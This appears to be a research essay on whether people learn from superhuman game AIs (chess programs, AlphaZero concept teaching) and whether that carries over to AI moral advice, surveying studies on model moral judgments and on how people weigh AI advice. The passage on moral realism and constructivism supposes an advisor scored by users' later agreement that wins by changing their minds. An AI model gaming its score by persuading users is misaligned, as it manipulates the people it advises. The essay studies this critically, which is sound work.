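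The gain was small, about 11 rating points. It raises a player's expected score against a formerly equal opponent from 50 percent to about 51.6 percent, if a draw counts as half a win. But Gaessler and Piezunka knew only where players lived, not whether they owned a chess computer. In a 1987 market survey, about one in six West German chess players had one. The share may have been higher among tournament players, but those who trained with a computer probably gained more than 11 points. In games between Western and Soviet players, access to chess computers raised the chance of winning by six percentage points, more than a gain of 11 rating points would predict. So the size of the effect is uncertain.

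The fall of the Iron Curtain in 1989 also weakens the comparison, because Soviet players gained other advantages that year besides chess computers, such as easier travel. The political changes are less able to explain differences within each region. Access mainly helped players who were weaker than the best machine on sale. The first models played like amateurs at best, but those of the 1990s reached grandmaster strength, so more and more players could learn from them. Players in countries with few tournaments gained more than those in countries with many, which suggests that the machines substituted for scarce human opponents. Players with access also entered fewer tournaments, so for some of them the machine replaced practice against people.

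Training with computers instead of people may have made players less able to exploit an opponent's mistakes. People make careless mistakes when they are tired or distracted and machines don't, so someone who trains with a machine sees fewer of them. Gaessler and Piezunka defined a blunder as a move among the worst tenth of moves, and found that an opponent's blunder raised the chance of winning by 32.4 percentage points for players without access to chess computers and by 29.6 points for players with access.

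They conclude that players who trained with machines did not learn to exploit human mistakes. That seems too strong to me, because these players exploited mistakes almost as well as the others and still won more often. The difference in how well they exploited mistakes is barely statistically significant. Part of it may even be arithmetic, since a player who was already likely to win has less to gain from an opponent's blunder.

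### Elite play over four decades

The very best players could learn little from chess computers in the 1980s. Nobody could buy Deep Blue, and programs that ran on ordinary computers overtook the top players only in the early to mid-2000s.

Bilalić, Graf and Vaci (2024), in *Computers and chess masters*, looked for signs of improvement among top players. For each year from 1985 to 2021, they picked the world's 20 highest-rated players, the 20 best under the age of 20 and the 20 best over 65. They used Stockfish, a program about 700 points stronger than Magnus Carlsen, the best human player, to score 11.6 million moves by these players and their opponents. Their main measure was an accuracy score that reaches 100 when every move matches the program's choice and barely penalizes mistakes in games that are already won. They left out each game's first ten moves, which players at this level know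 by heart, and everything after move 60.

The researchers expected two jumps in the quality of play. The first would come in the late 1990s, when home computers became powerful and the internet gave players access to game databases. The second would come in the late 2010s with programs built on neural networks, such as Google DeepMind's AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself.

To find the jumps, the researchers fitted several models to the data. One was a straight line. Others included one or two sudden jumps, which could come at different times for different age groups. They then left out one data point at a time and checked which model best predicted it. The best model had one jump, at a different time for each group, followed by a steady trend.

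The juniors' accuracy jumped around 1999, with nearly all the estimates falling between 1998 and 2000. The top 20 had no clear jump. Their accuracy was flat until the mid-1990s, improved gradually until the early 2010s and then leveled off. The seniors' accuracy jumped in the mid-2010s, before the new programs were available, but few of them had played in the early years, so this jump may only reflect better data.

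The juniors' jump fits what Gaessler and Piezunka found. The best juniors were about 200 points weaker than the top 20, so programs overtook them sooner, while they were still learning the game. The age of the youngest grandmasters fell in the same period. Bobby Fischer earned the title at 15 and a half in 1958, a record that stood until 1991, and by 2002 the record was 12 years and 7 months. But programs and the internet arrived together, and Bilalić and colleagues can't say which helped more.

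They also found a correlation of 0.75 between the top 20 players' accuracy and the strength of the best program on sale. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because almost anything that grew steadily over those decades would correlate with better play.

The neural-network programs had no detectable effect on the best players. Accuracy even fell in 2020 and 2021, perhaps because games were faster or because players competed from home during the pandemic. Carlsen called AlphaZero his "hero" and said it had changed his style. He went unbeaten for 125 games between 2018 and 2020, but his accuracy in those years was slightly below its peak in 2012 and 2013.

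Go players improved sharply after 2017 but chess players did not, and Bilalić and colleagues suggest that this is because chess players had less left to learn. Before AlphaGo, the best Go program was rated about 2,000 when the best human was rated almost 4,000, and the new programs soon passed 5,000. In chess, older programs were already rated about 200 points above any human, and neural networks added fewer than 30 points. Chess is also the simpler game, and some top players already reach 97 percent accuracy over a whole year. Another possible reason is that the Go studies included a much wider range of players.

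The chess study may have missed some improvement because it left out the first ten moves. In Go, the gains were largest in the opening. The chess data also end in 2021, only three years after a free program based on AlphaZero's method came out.

### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Perhaps AlphaZero knows things that players don't pick up just by looking at its games. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract such knowledge from the program and teach it to people. By a concept they mean a unit of knowledge that helps a player solve a task. Inside AlphaZero, they represent it as a list of weights, one for each artificial neuron in a layer of the network. Their procedure had five steps:

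1. They took two versions of AlphaZero that were 75 rating points apart, a large gap at that level, and collected positions where the two disagreed about the best move. Whatever the stronger version knew about these positions, it had learned late in training.
2. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rejected. They then searched for weights that told the two apart.
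3. They tested whether another AI could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20 percent of positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This stage eliminated 97.6 percent of the concepts.
4. They tested whether the concept was new to people. They tried to reconstruct its weights from patterns of network activity in AlphaZero's games, and then from patterns in human games. If AlphaZero's games didn't give the better reconstruction, they dropped the concept. This removed another 27 percent of those that were left.
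5. They turned the remaining concepts into chess puzzles and gave some of them to grandmasters.

The second step uses a simple condition:

v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) for every step t

Here v is the list of weights, z⁺(t) is the network's activity t moves into the chosen line, and z⁻(t) is its activity at the same point in a rejected line. Multiplying the weights by the activity and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. The chosen line must score at least as high as the rejected one at every t. If the plan is to avoid something, such as losing a piece, the inequality is reversed. The method keeps most of the weights at zero so that v represents one concept instead of a mixture.

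One concept involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, then retreated to the good square after Black pushed a pawn to drive it away. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance exposes Black's king. White can then give up the queen for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade, and get the better position. The same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not moved.

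Four grandmasters took part, all current or former holders of a world championship title. They first attempted four puzzles on each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines of play, but no explanation in words, and finally attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
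|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together they went from 25 percent correct to 47 percent. Of the 13 concepts, they did better on eight, the same on three and worse on two.

The study had only four participants and about a hundred answers, so it shows at most that such teaching can work. It also had no control group. Schut and colleagues assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random, so the second round was not easier by design, but they acknowledge that the grandmasters may just have learned to look for strange moves. A second group could have studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions before taking the same test. The researchers made this comparison only with their AI students, which learned less from random positions than from examples of the concept.

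*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, describes a failed attempt to teach grandmasters to gain space instead of hurrying to win back a lost pawn. In the final round, a grandmaster considered AlphaZero's move but rejected it because Black's rook could then defend the extra pawn. AlphaZero's line showed that the rook would be badly placed there. Several times, grandmasters mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something more familiar. They may have understood the idea but not trusted it enough to use it.

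### Moves the opponent hasn't studied

Agreement with AlphaZero is an imperfect measure of how well someone plays against people, because AlphaZero searches for the best move against a perfect opponent. A human in a drawn position may instead complicate the game and hope for a mistake.

Elite players increasingly think this way about openings, because their opponents prepare with the same programs. According to TechSpot, masters often play the first 10 to 20 moves from memory, following lines that both players have checked and know to be equal. Bilalić and colleagues start scoring at move 11, so they partly measure memory. In the 2018 world championship match between Carlsen and Fabiano Caruana, all 12 regular games ended in draws. Carlsen has since promoted freestyle chess, which shuffles the starting position so that memorized openings are of little use.

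Some younger grandmasters instead choose moves that programs rate as equal or slightly worse but that few people have studied. Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu of India, then 18, did this at the 2024 Candidates Tournament, which selects the world champion's challenger. In one game he met the Ruy Lopez, a classical opening, with a reply that programs had long rated as flawed. Peter Leko, a former challenger commentating live, said he had not seen it in 25 years. The opponent had to think for himself and lost. Hikaru Nakamura tried a similar surprise in another game at the tournament, but only drew.

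*Beware the Centaur's Hooves* (Speelman, 2026) describes how openings prepared with a program can still unsettle even the strongest players. Its first example is Caruana's preparation for the final of the Grand Chess Tour. Its last is from 1918, long before computers, when Frank Marshall surprised José Raúl Capablanca with a new gambit in New York. Programs now let players check at home that a strange move is safe, but players still have to judge which safe move will trouble a particular opponent.

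These individual games don't show how often such surprises work, but they suggest a problem with scoring human play by a program's standards. A player who deliberately chooses the second-best move gets a lower accuracy score even if the move wins the game. If more players did this in the late 2010s, the scores may understate how much players improved.

Some events let players consult a program during the game, and these players are called centaurs. In *Artificial intelligence and the changing sources of competitive advantage*, Krakowski, Luger and Raisch (2023) compared the same players in ordinary, centaur and program-only tournaments. They conclude that adopting AI makes people's traditional competitive skills obsolete. Strong solo players are therefore not necessarily the strongest centaurs.

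### What chess adds to Go

Strong Go programs reached professionals so suddenly that nearly everyone had a lot to learn at once. Chess computers took almost 30 years to go from amateur level to beating everyone, so it is easier to see who benefited. A chess program helped players weaker than it, especially those with few good opponents nearby. But once programs were well ahead of everyone, further improvements did little for the best players.

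How players are taught probably matters too. Go professionals could try their own move on the board and see how the program refuted it. The four grandmasters could only study finished lines. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves against AlphaZero and see its replies. An experiment could compare the two methods, with grandmasters or club players.

Finally, a program that assumes perfect opponents gives players little practice against people who make mistakes. INSEAD Knowledge's *How AI Can Improve Human Performance* recommends combining AI training with practice against people. Players may not do this on their own, since those who could buy a chess computer entered fewer tournaments.

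## Whether gains made in games can carry over to moral questions

Go professionals learned from programs under unusually good conditions. They all agreed on what winning meant, could test any move within seconds, and eventually had to play without help. Conditions are much worse for someone who asks a chatbot about a friend's expense claims, though how much worse depends on which part of her problem she asks about.

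### Goals, scores and feedback

In Go, both players know how the game will be scored before the first move, including details set by convention, such as whether White gets 6.5 or 7.5 extra points. In the expense case, the woman also has to choose the goal. She could try to do the least harm, keep faith with her employer, or stand by her friend. An advisor that pursues one of these aims for her has already made most of the decision.

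Go players trust KataGo's win rates, which are only a program's estimates, because KataGo wins. If those estimates were badly wrong, it would lose to opponents who judged positions better, and the rules of Go determine the winner regardless of anyone's opinion. A chatbot's moral advice has no such independent test, since readers can only rate it.

Feedback on moral decisions is also much slower. A player sees the win rate drop right after a bad move and can study hundreds of similar positions in a week. The woman decides only once whether to report her friend. She may hear months later that her friend lost her job, but she will never find out what would have happened if she had kept quiet. Even if she knew, that might not tell her whether she was right. If the friend finds a better job and thanks her, that could just be luck. Luck affects single games of Go too, but professionals play enough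 of them for it to average out.

A player can also take back a move, try another and watch the program refute it. The woman could similarly ask a chatbot to act out the conversation with her friend, then start again with a different first sentence. But a refutation in Go works against any opponent, while the chatbot is guessing how her friend would respond from a few lines of description. It is safer for her to vary the case itself, by doubling the money, removing the divorce, or replacing her friend with the colleague she dislikes, and see whether her verdict changes. She loses nothing by doing this, and it shows her which features her verdict depends on. If two of her verdicts conflict, though, she has nothing like the result of a game to show which one she should give up.

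### Learning without human examples

Leela Zero and KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against themselves. Because the rules determined who had won each game, the programs could discover good moves that human experts had dismissed. Chatbots learn from human writing, and developers then adjust them using people's ratings and written standards. Two copies of a chatbot could argue about the expense fraud, but no rule would determine which copy had won. If developers asked human judges to pick a winner, the chatbot would learn what persuades the judges.

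An AI can start from human examples and still surpass humans. The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol first learned to imitate human games and then improved by playing against itself. It needed a reliable score to become better than the players it had imitated.

An advisor may not have to be superhuman to be useful. The first home chess computers were far weaker than grandmasters, but they still helped players weaker than themselves. A moral advisor only has to be better than its user at something the user gets wrong, and learning from human judgments might be enough for that. If a thousand people judge a case and err in different directions, their average verdict will be better than most of the individual ones. But averaging can't remove the mistakes that nearly everyone makes, which are the ones a user is least likely to notice herself.

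### Having to play alone

The ban on computer help is probably the most important condition for learning a skill. Professionals know months in advance that they will have to judge positions by themselves, with prize money at stake, so they have a strong reason to work out why a program's move is good. Players preparing for events that allow a program's help have less reason to do so.

The woman is free to ask a chatbot about the fraud, then about how to apologize to her friend, then about next year's dilemma. The charity dinner does test her unaided judgment, but the test comes without warning and nobody scores it, so she may not notice if she fails. The Go results come from ambitious people who trained with AI for a test they had to take alone, so they are much weaker evidence about people who expect always to have AI at hand.

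In *AI can uncover humanity's unknown unknowns*, Hall and Vold argue that we should treat AI as a teacher as well as a tool, and learn how it beat us at Go. They draw on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who thought that children learn with the help of a "more knowledgeable other", who supports them on tasks they can't yet do alone, then gradually withdraws the support. Go players have to do without AI's support in tournaments. But a chatbot normally answers the hundredth question as fully as the first, and a company that sells subscriptions has little reason to change that.

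A user could set her own rule, such as writing down her verdict and reasons before she opens the chatbot, but that rule is easy to break late at night before a difficult conversation. A hospital could require its ethics committee to follow the same rule.

### Which parts of the expense fraud an AI could correct

These differences rule out copying the Go results over to morality as a whole. They leave room for partial transfer, because a dilemma is seldom a single question. Whether the woman should report her friend depends on several smaller questions, and people can check the answers to some of them:

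| Question | What could show that her answer is wrong |
|---|---|
| Were the dinners private? | Receipts, calendars, the clients named on the claims |
| Must she report fraud she knows about? | Her contract, or an employment lawyer |
| Who else could suffer if she keeps quiet? | The signatures on the claims, the company's audit rules |
| Will the company go easier on someone who repays? | Its past cases, and later the outcome |
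| Is she treating her friend as she would treat others? | Her own verdict when the names change |
| How much may a friend ask of her? | No agreed test |
| Is it fair to the manager to wait a week? | Partly the audit dates, partly no agreed test |

The question about her contract is the most like Go, because the contract's wording can show that she is wrong, whatever she or the chatbot thinks about loyalty. The chatbot may be wrong too, since it hasn't seen the contract unless she pastes it in, but once she does, they can both check the wording.

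Predictions are harder to check. Suppose the chatbot says the company will probably let her friend repay the money and stay. If the company fires the friend, the forecast may still have been reasonable. An advisor would have to make many forecasts before anyone could judge its accuracy, and an individual user won't see enough of them.

A chatbot also has an advantage over a Go program as a teacher because it can explain itself in words. It can point out that the manager signed the claims and will have to answer for them in an audit. The woman can check that against what she knows about the company. She may also remember the point at the charity dinner and wonder who approved the contract. But an explanation is weaker evidence than a refutation on the board, because a fluent chatbot can explain a bad verdict as smoothly as a good one.

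The chatbot can report what various philosophers think about how much a friend may ask of her, and remind her of what she said about the driver. But if it tells her that loyalty matters less than she believes, she has no way to tell whether it has corrected her or just disagreed with her.

How much this limits the advisor depends on the case. If it turns out that employees can repay wrong claims without penalty before the end of the year, there may be little left to argue about. But if the company fires everyone it catches, learning this only sharpens the conflict between honesty and loyalty.

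### Whether models read the case correctly

A strong Go player has to see where the stones are, and a moral advisor similarly has to understand what was done. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested this in language models with 30 one-sentence descriptions of good and bad acts, mostly taken from earlier psychology experiments. They changed a few letters or words in each so that it looked almost the same but meant something quite different. They then asked 374 Americans to rate either the original or the altered sentences from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and four language models to rate both.

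On the original sentences, the models' ratings correlated almost perfectly with people's, at 0.97 or higher. The altered sentences showed that some of this agreement was shallow. People thought it wrong to take a shortcut in a marathon in order to win (−2.5) and fairly good to run the course in order to win (+1.2). GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated both about −3.9. It also rated a campaign to free rightfully convicted prisoners as highly as one to free wrongfully convicted prisoners. On average, the changes moved people's ratings by 2.2 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. They moved the ratings of Centaur, which other researchers had trained on about ten million human responses from psychology experiments, by 1.25 points. This was somewhat better than GPT-4o-mini, but no better than the ordinary model Centaur was built on.

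People made reading mistakes too. They gave +1.8 to someone who helped a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection, which suggests that many of them skimmed the sentence.

All four models are old, and current ones may well pass this test, but the result still shows that testing only on familiar cases can mislead. A researcher who had tested GPT-4o-mini only on the original sentences would have concluded that it judged like a human. Go programs meet new positions in almost every game and play them well. Advisors need the same ability to handle new cases, because no user's friend, manager and contract are quite like those in the training data.

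### How models weigh one patient against another

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, examined how AI models weigh considerations against each other by asking nine of them which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Earlier experiments had put the same choices to hundreds of people. They were ordinary research participants, with no medical training specified in *Who gets the kidney?*, Penn State's account of the study (Fetzer, 2026).

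When one patient was better placed in every respect, more than 90 percent of people typically chose that patient, and so did the models. When patients differed only in age or drinking, most people chose the younger patient or the lighter drinker, and the models mostly did too. But the models varied on family dependents. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, favored patients with fewer dependents, unlike most people.

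The differences grew when considerations conflicted. In one experiment, 289 people and the models compared eight kinds of patient, who were 30 or 70 years old, drank rarely or heavily, and were otherwise healthy or had skin cancer in remission. People generally cared more about age than about drinking, but might still pass over a young patient who both drank heavily and had had cancer. Two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek chose the younger patient regardless of anything else, and Meta's Llama 3.3 likewise chose the lighter drinker. Such a rule is called lexicographic, meaning that no amount of the less important consideration can outweigh the more important one.

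In transplant cases that earlier researchers had designed to divide people, most models often chose the patient most people had rejected. The models gave more weight than people did to the years of life a transplant would add and to how much the patient would work afterwards, and less to how long the patient had been waiting.

The models' answers also varied less than people's. Across 14 choices, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, compared with between 0.2 and 6 percent of each model's answers. The comparison is limited because each model answered the same questions 60 times, while the human answers came from different people. One person who answered 60 times might be just as predictable. Dickerson and colleagues reply that the comparison is fair for their purpose, which was to learn what happens when everyone consults the same system.

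A better test of indecision is to let each respondent flip a coin instead of choosing. People used this option much more often than any model did. The models also rarely took it when the researchers reworded it as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information". An advisor that always has an answer gives a user with a hard dilemma no sign that thoughtful people disagree about it.

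The researchers then trained four smaller models on 3,960 choices by 132 people. The best model correctly predicted 58 percent of the same people's other choices before training and 77 percent afterwards. A decision tree, a simple statistical method that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions, did equally well. The trained models also began to flip coins, but mostly in cases where the person had not, and they still picked a patient in more than three-quarters of the cases where the person had chosen the coin.

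### When disagreement is an error

A model that disagrees with people about kidney allocation is not necessarily a bad moral judge. Weaker players can learn from a stronger one only if it sometimes disagrees with them. If KataGo had always chosen the move most professionals preferred, it would have scored perfectly on agreement but been useless to them for training. Similarly, teaching a model to reproduce people's choices makes it better at predicting those choices, but people can then learn less from it.

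Go players settle such disagreements by playing on, but no later result can settle who should have received a kidney. Giving it to the patient who will gain the most years of life and giving it to whoever has waited longest are both respectable positions in medical ethics. As Dickerson told Fetzer, "there isn't always a single objectively correct answer" when people allocate something scarce.

Some mistakes can still be identified without an agreed answer. Running a marathon to win isn't wrong under any moral theory, so GPT-4o-mini had clearly misread the sentence. Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older Google model, was inconsistent about whether dependents counted for or against a patient, and the two answers can't both be right. A preference for patients with fewer dependents is also hard to defend, although ignoring dependents altogether is defensible.

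The result for another altered sentence from the wording study is harder to interpret. People thought it wrong to set traps to kill stray cats but acceptable to set them for rats, while the models objected to both. Schröder and colleagues say the models overlooked a moral distinction. But a philosopher who thinks animals' suffering counts equally whatever their species might say the people were mistaken. Given the models' other failures, it is more likely that they read the sentence carelessly than that they took a principled position, but we can't tell from their ratings alone.

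### Mathematics and research proposals

Two recent research cases suggest that being able to check an AI's work matters more than whether the subject is a game. The first is 3SUM, the problem of determining whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes time proportional to n² for a list of n numbers. Computer scientists had found only tiny improvements in decades, and they based many of their results on the assumption that nobody could lower the exponent.

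A version of Anthropic's Claude lowered the exponent in the running time for 3SUM below 2. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) reports that an Anthropic employee had asked the model to check and improve some cryptographic constructions, and that it came up with the algorithm without human input. The exponent in the published version is 1.9992, which is a negligible gain in practice but refutes the assumption that no algorithm could go below 2.

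The algorithm adapts a 1982 method for multiplying large tables of numbers, leaving out the steps used only for entries nobody needs. The two computer scientists had tried similar ideas before, with different algebraic formulas, and failed. The model's version let them work out which properties of its formula made the idea succeed. They simplified and strengthened the algorithm, and derived another version that answers queries one at a time and refutes other conjectures. A model then verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof.

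This is learning in much the same sense as in Go. The mathematicians didn't have to trust Claude, and they reached results it had not given them. But they had Claude's help while writing the paper, so the paper doesn't show how much better they would now do alone. They were also among the few people prepared to learn from this proof.

Deciding which research is worth doing is more like moral judgment than playing a game is, because there is often no result to check in advance. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could judge AI safety research proposals. The study had to use experts' opinions as the standard, and the experts disagreed. Ten researchers scored proposals that Claude had written. At first, any two researchers shown the same pair of proposals preferred the same one only 53 percent of the time, hardly better than chance. Agreement rose to 68 percent when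 the researchers discussed their scores in pairs and the study counted only judgments they were strongly confident about.

The final test contains 92 pairs of proposals, and in each pair an expert had scored one proposal clearly higher than the other. Baig and colleagues estimate that other experts would agree with that preference 77 percent of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 percent of the time, and nearly all the others were close to chance. The models had no round of discussion, so the comparison somewhat favors the humans.

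A model with better taste than the experts would also have scored badly here, but some of the failures are hard to explain that way. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the probabilities models gave by up to 25 percentage points. The models also put too much weight on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on that. The researchers could see this in the models' written reasons, which is a point in favor of advisors that explain themselves.

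*IdeaTaste* (2026) gives another reason to doubt that the models were ahead of the experts. It compared more than 90,000 AI-written research proposals, based on literature up to 2025, with papers that researchers published in 2026. Experts who reviewed proposals without knowing who wrote them gave the worst reviews to AI proposals whose ideas no human paper shared. Unlike a Go program's strange moves, which often turned out to be strong, a language model's strange proposals seem mostly to be weak. However, reviewers may also undervalue ideas they don't recognize, and the only sure test is to carry out the projects.

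The experts' discussions also give a rough idea of how far a dispute about values can be narrowed. About half of their disagreements came from misreading a proposal, not knowing earlier work, or making different predictions, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. Only 21 percent came from weighing criteria such as importance and novelty differently. That share is probably larger in moral disputes, where people have often known the facts for years. But an advisor that cleared up only the misreadings and missing facts would still be useful.

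### How moral realists and anti-realists read the analogy

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks of them. On this view the analogy with Go is quite close, because a position can be lost even if both players believe it is won. An AI could therefore find moral truths that people have missed, but we might not recognize them. Mathematicians face the same difficulty in principle and solve it with proofs. The nearest moral equivalent is an argument that convinces people who started out opposed to its conclusion. However, chatbots can shift people's moral ratings in whichever direction the chatbots are instructed to, so an argument's success in convincing people is poor evidence that its conclusion is true.

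Anti-realists deny that there are moral truths independent of what people think or feel, but some still accept that moral judgment can be better or worse. Expressivists, for example, think that moral judgments express attitudes such as approval, but they can still want those attitudes to be consistent and based on accurate information. They can therefore welcome an advisor that corrects the woman about her contract, though they wouldn't describe it as having more insight into morality than she does.

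Constructivists, whom many philosophers count as anti-realists, might find the analogy more persuasive. They think that moral truths depend on what people would accept if they reasoned well. People invented the rules of Go, yet some moves are objectively bad under those rules. Morality may work the same way, in which case an AI could help the woman find out what she would conclude after careful reflection, much as Giubilini and Savulescu hoped.

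But a moral advisor can change the conclusion it is supposed to predict, whereas KataGo can't change who won a game by persuading the players. If developers score the advisor by whether users later agree with its advice, it can score well by changing their minds. A constructivist therefore has to say which kinds of influence count as helping someone reason well. Pointing out who signed the expense claims surely counts, but repeating for an hour that real friends keep secrets surely doesn't, even if the woman ends up sincerely convinced.

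## Whether people weigh AI moral advice or follow it

Suppose the woman in sales says how sure she is, from 0 to 100, that she should report her friend. She starts at 40. A chatbot puts the figure at 80 and explains why, and she moves to 60. Psychologists measure the advice's influence by how much of the distance she covered:

Weight of advice = (final judgment − first judgment) / (advice − first judgment)

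Here the weight is (60 − 40) / (80 − 40), or 0.5. The weight is 0 if someone ignores the advice and 1 if they adopt it completely.

A high weight doesn't prove deference, because it measures only how far she moved and not why. She might move to 80 because the chatbot mentioned a clause in her contract and she looked it up. Or she might move only to 50 and still be deferring, if she moved only because she assumes chatbots are usually partly right.

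A better test is whether people give good advice more weight than bad. Suppose two chatbots both recommend reporting the friend, but one cites the contract and the other argues that nobody going through a divorce can be trusted with money. If the woman changes her opinion equally in response to both, she isn't assessing their reasons. *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* summarizes earlier research which found that people generally give better advice more weight, and that they discount advice when they feel confident. With moral advice, however, someone has to decide which advice is better. Researchers can partly avoid this by giving different people opposite advice on the same case. The two verdicts can't both be right, so if people move readily towards whichever one they get, some must be moving towards a wrong verdict.

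### Opposite advice on the same dilemma

For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023) asked ChatGPT several times, two weeks after its release in 2022, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. Sometimes it argued for the sacrifice and sometimes against. The researchers kept three answers of each kind and showed one to each of 1,851 Americans, along with one of two versions of the trolley problem. In one version, participants could save the five by switching the trolley to a track with one person on it, while in the other they could do so only by pushing a stranger off a bridge. Some participants were told that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral advisor.

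People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading advice in favor of it than after reading advice against it. In the bridge version, the majority view changed with the advice. Knowing that the advice came from ChatGPT made little difference. Afterwards, 80 percent said they would have made the same judgment without advice. But the judgments they said they would have made still depended on the advice they had read, so they underestimated its influence.

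The study's estimate of that influence is probably too high. Krügel and colleagues analyzed only the 767 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. They had planned this in advance, but people who paid no attention to the advice were presumably more likely to fail the check and be excluded. Participants also gave no judgment before reading the advice, so we can't calculate how much weight they gave it.

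The same researchers have also studied a conflict closer to the expense fraud, between friendship and duty. In a seminar presentation, Ostermaier, Uhl and Krügel (2023) described three experiments in which about 1,600 people had to choose between the two. Their advisor was either a human or an AI, which the researchers presented as trustworthy, possibly untrustworthy or untrustworthy. Krügel and colleagues conclude from their earlier experiments that people readily follow moral advice from bots despite clear warning signs. This is more worrying than the trolley result, because a source's unreliability is one of the easiest reasons to discount its advice.

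### How often people change their minds

People seem much less compliant when they have already made a choice. Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, ran four studies comparing AI and human advisors. In the last one, 358 people made a choice in each of four dilemmas and then read two sentences of advice. The wording was the same whether the advice supposedly came from ChatGPT or from an earlier participant. They then said how likely they were to choose the same option again. When the advice opposed their first choice, most people kept to it:

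| Advice opposing the first choice | Switched after human advice | Switched after AI advice |
|---|---|---|
| To act altruistically | 18 of 52 (35%) | 13 of 53 (25%) |
| Not to sacrifice anyone | 11 of 47 (23%) | 6 of 36 (17%) |
| To act selfishly | 10 of 95 (11%) | 10 of 92 (11%) |
| To sacrifice one for many | 10 of 100 (10%) | 7 of 94 (7%) |
| All | 49 of 294 (17%) | 36 of 275 (13%) |

The difference between human and AI advisors could easily be due to chance. The content of the advice mattered more. Wolff estimates that among people who first chose the selfish option in an everyday dilemma, 24 percent switched after altruistic advice and 7 percent after selfish advice. Selfish advice had little effect on people who first chose the altruistic option, of whom 5 percent switched after selfish advice and 3 percent after altruistic advice.

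This may be a sign that people weigh advice, since most of us think altruistic advice is usually better. But people who chose the selfish option may already have been less sure of their choice, or may have wanted to look better the second time. Wolff also found that people were more likely to follow advice they rated as helpful. They rated the advice after reading it, though, so they may have called it helpful because they had followed it.

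Wolff also reports that people's final answers, given on a sliding scale, shifted towards the advice even when they didn't switch sides, but the analysis doesn't support this claim. It covers only cases where the advice opposed the first choice, so everyone who got altruistic advice had started on the selfish side. The gap between the groups mostly reflects where they started. If people had also answered on a sliding scale before the advice, Wolff could have calculated how much weight they gave it.

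The first study was larger, with 1,168 participants, and gave the advice before people chose. Advice against sacrificing someone raised the odds that people would refuse to by about 75 percent, whether it came from an AI or a human moral expert, while advice in favor of the sacrifice had no clear effect. The influence was smaller than this increase suggests. The advice was random, so people who ignored it would still have matched it half the time. Participants matched the AI's advice 55 percent of the time, roughly what we would expect if they followed it in one decision out of ten and ignored it in the rest.

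In another of the studies, people got advice from an AI and a human at once. When the two disagreed, people's decisions depended on what the advice was and how helpful it seemed, not on which advisor gave it.

### Whether the AI gives reasons

Advice with reasons gives people something to weigh. In *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026) tested how much difference reasons make. They adapted Solomon Asch's conformity experiments, in which people hear a group give a wrong answer before giving their own. The 165 participants in Moscow were split into four groups and judged 18 dilemmas. One group heard no other answers. Another joined a video call with six people who were secretly following a script. The other two groups heard a synthetic voice that they believed was an AI's. One of these groups heard only a verdict, while the other also heard a sentence or two of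 ethical reasoning. In 12 of the dilemmas, the scripted answers contradicted common moral norms.

The AI's verdicts had less influence than the human group when they came without reasons, and about as much when they came with reasons. Participants answered both aloud and on a private form. After they heard the human group, 56 percent of their spoken answers differed from their private ones, which suggests that many agreed aloud just to avoid standing out. The figure was below 3 percent in both AI groups.

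Venerina and colleagues infer that the AI's reasons really changed people's minds. If so, this looks more like weighing advice than deferring to it. But a sentence that mentions harm minimization may persuade people because it sounds learned, and the experiment didn't compare good arguments with bad ones. The conformity score is also hard to interpret. The researchers say its baseline came from people who answered without influence, yet they count answers closer to that baseline as more conformist. Presumably they reversed the baseline, since the scripted answers were meant to oppose it, but they don't say so.

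### Advice that reverses, and shifts that last

An advisor that contradicts itself gives people a good reason to trust it less. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested this with 62 American military cadets who had worked with either a robot or a human assistant for three months. The cadets then faced an imaginary war and could choose among five ways to divide millions of deaths between soldiers and civilians. Option 1 spared all the civilians, while option 5 spared all the soldiers and caused fewer deaths overall.

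The assistant first recommended option 5, which minimized total deaths, and thirty cadets changed their answers. The assistant then recommended the opposite, protecting civilians even if more soldiers died, and 28 of those 30 changed their answers again. Sixteen returned to their original answers. Robot and human assistants had similar effects.

The cadets' median answer rose from 2 to 3 after the first recommendation, so by the formula its weight was (3 − 2) / (5 − 2), or about a third. But about half of the cadets didn't change their answers at all. Those who did seem to have followed whatever they heard last, though the second recommendation may instead have reminded them of something they had cared about from the start. The study had no group that answered three times without advice, so we don't know how many cadets would have changed their answers anyway.

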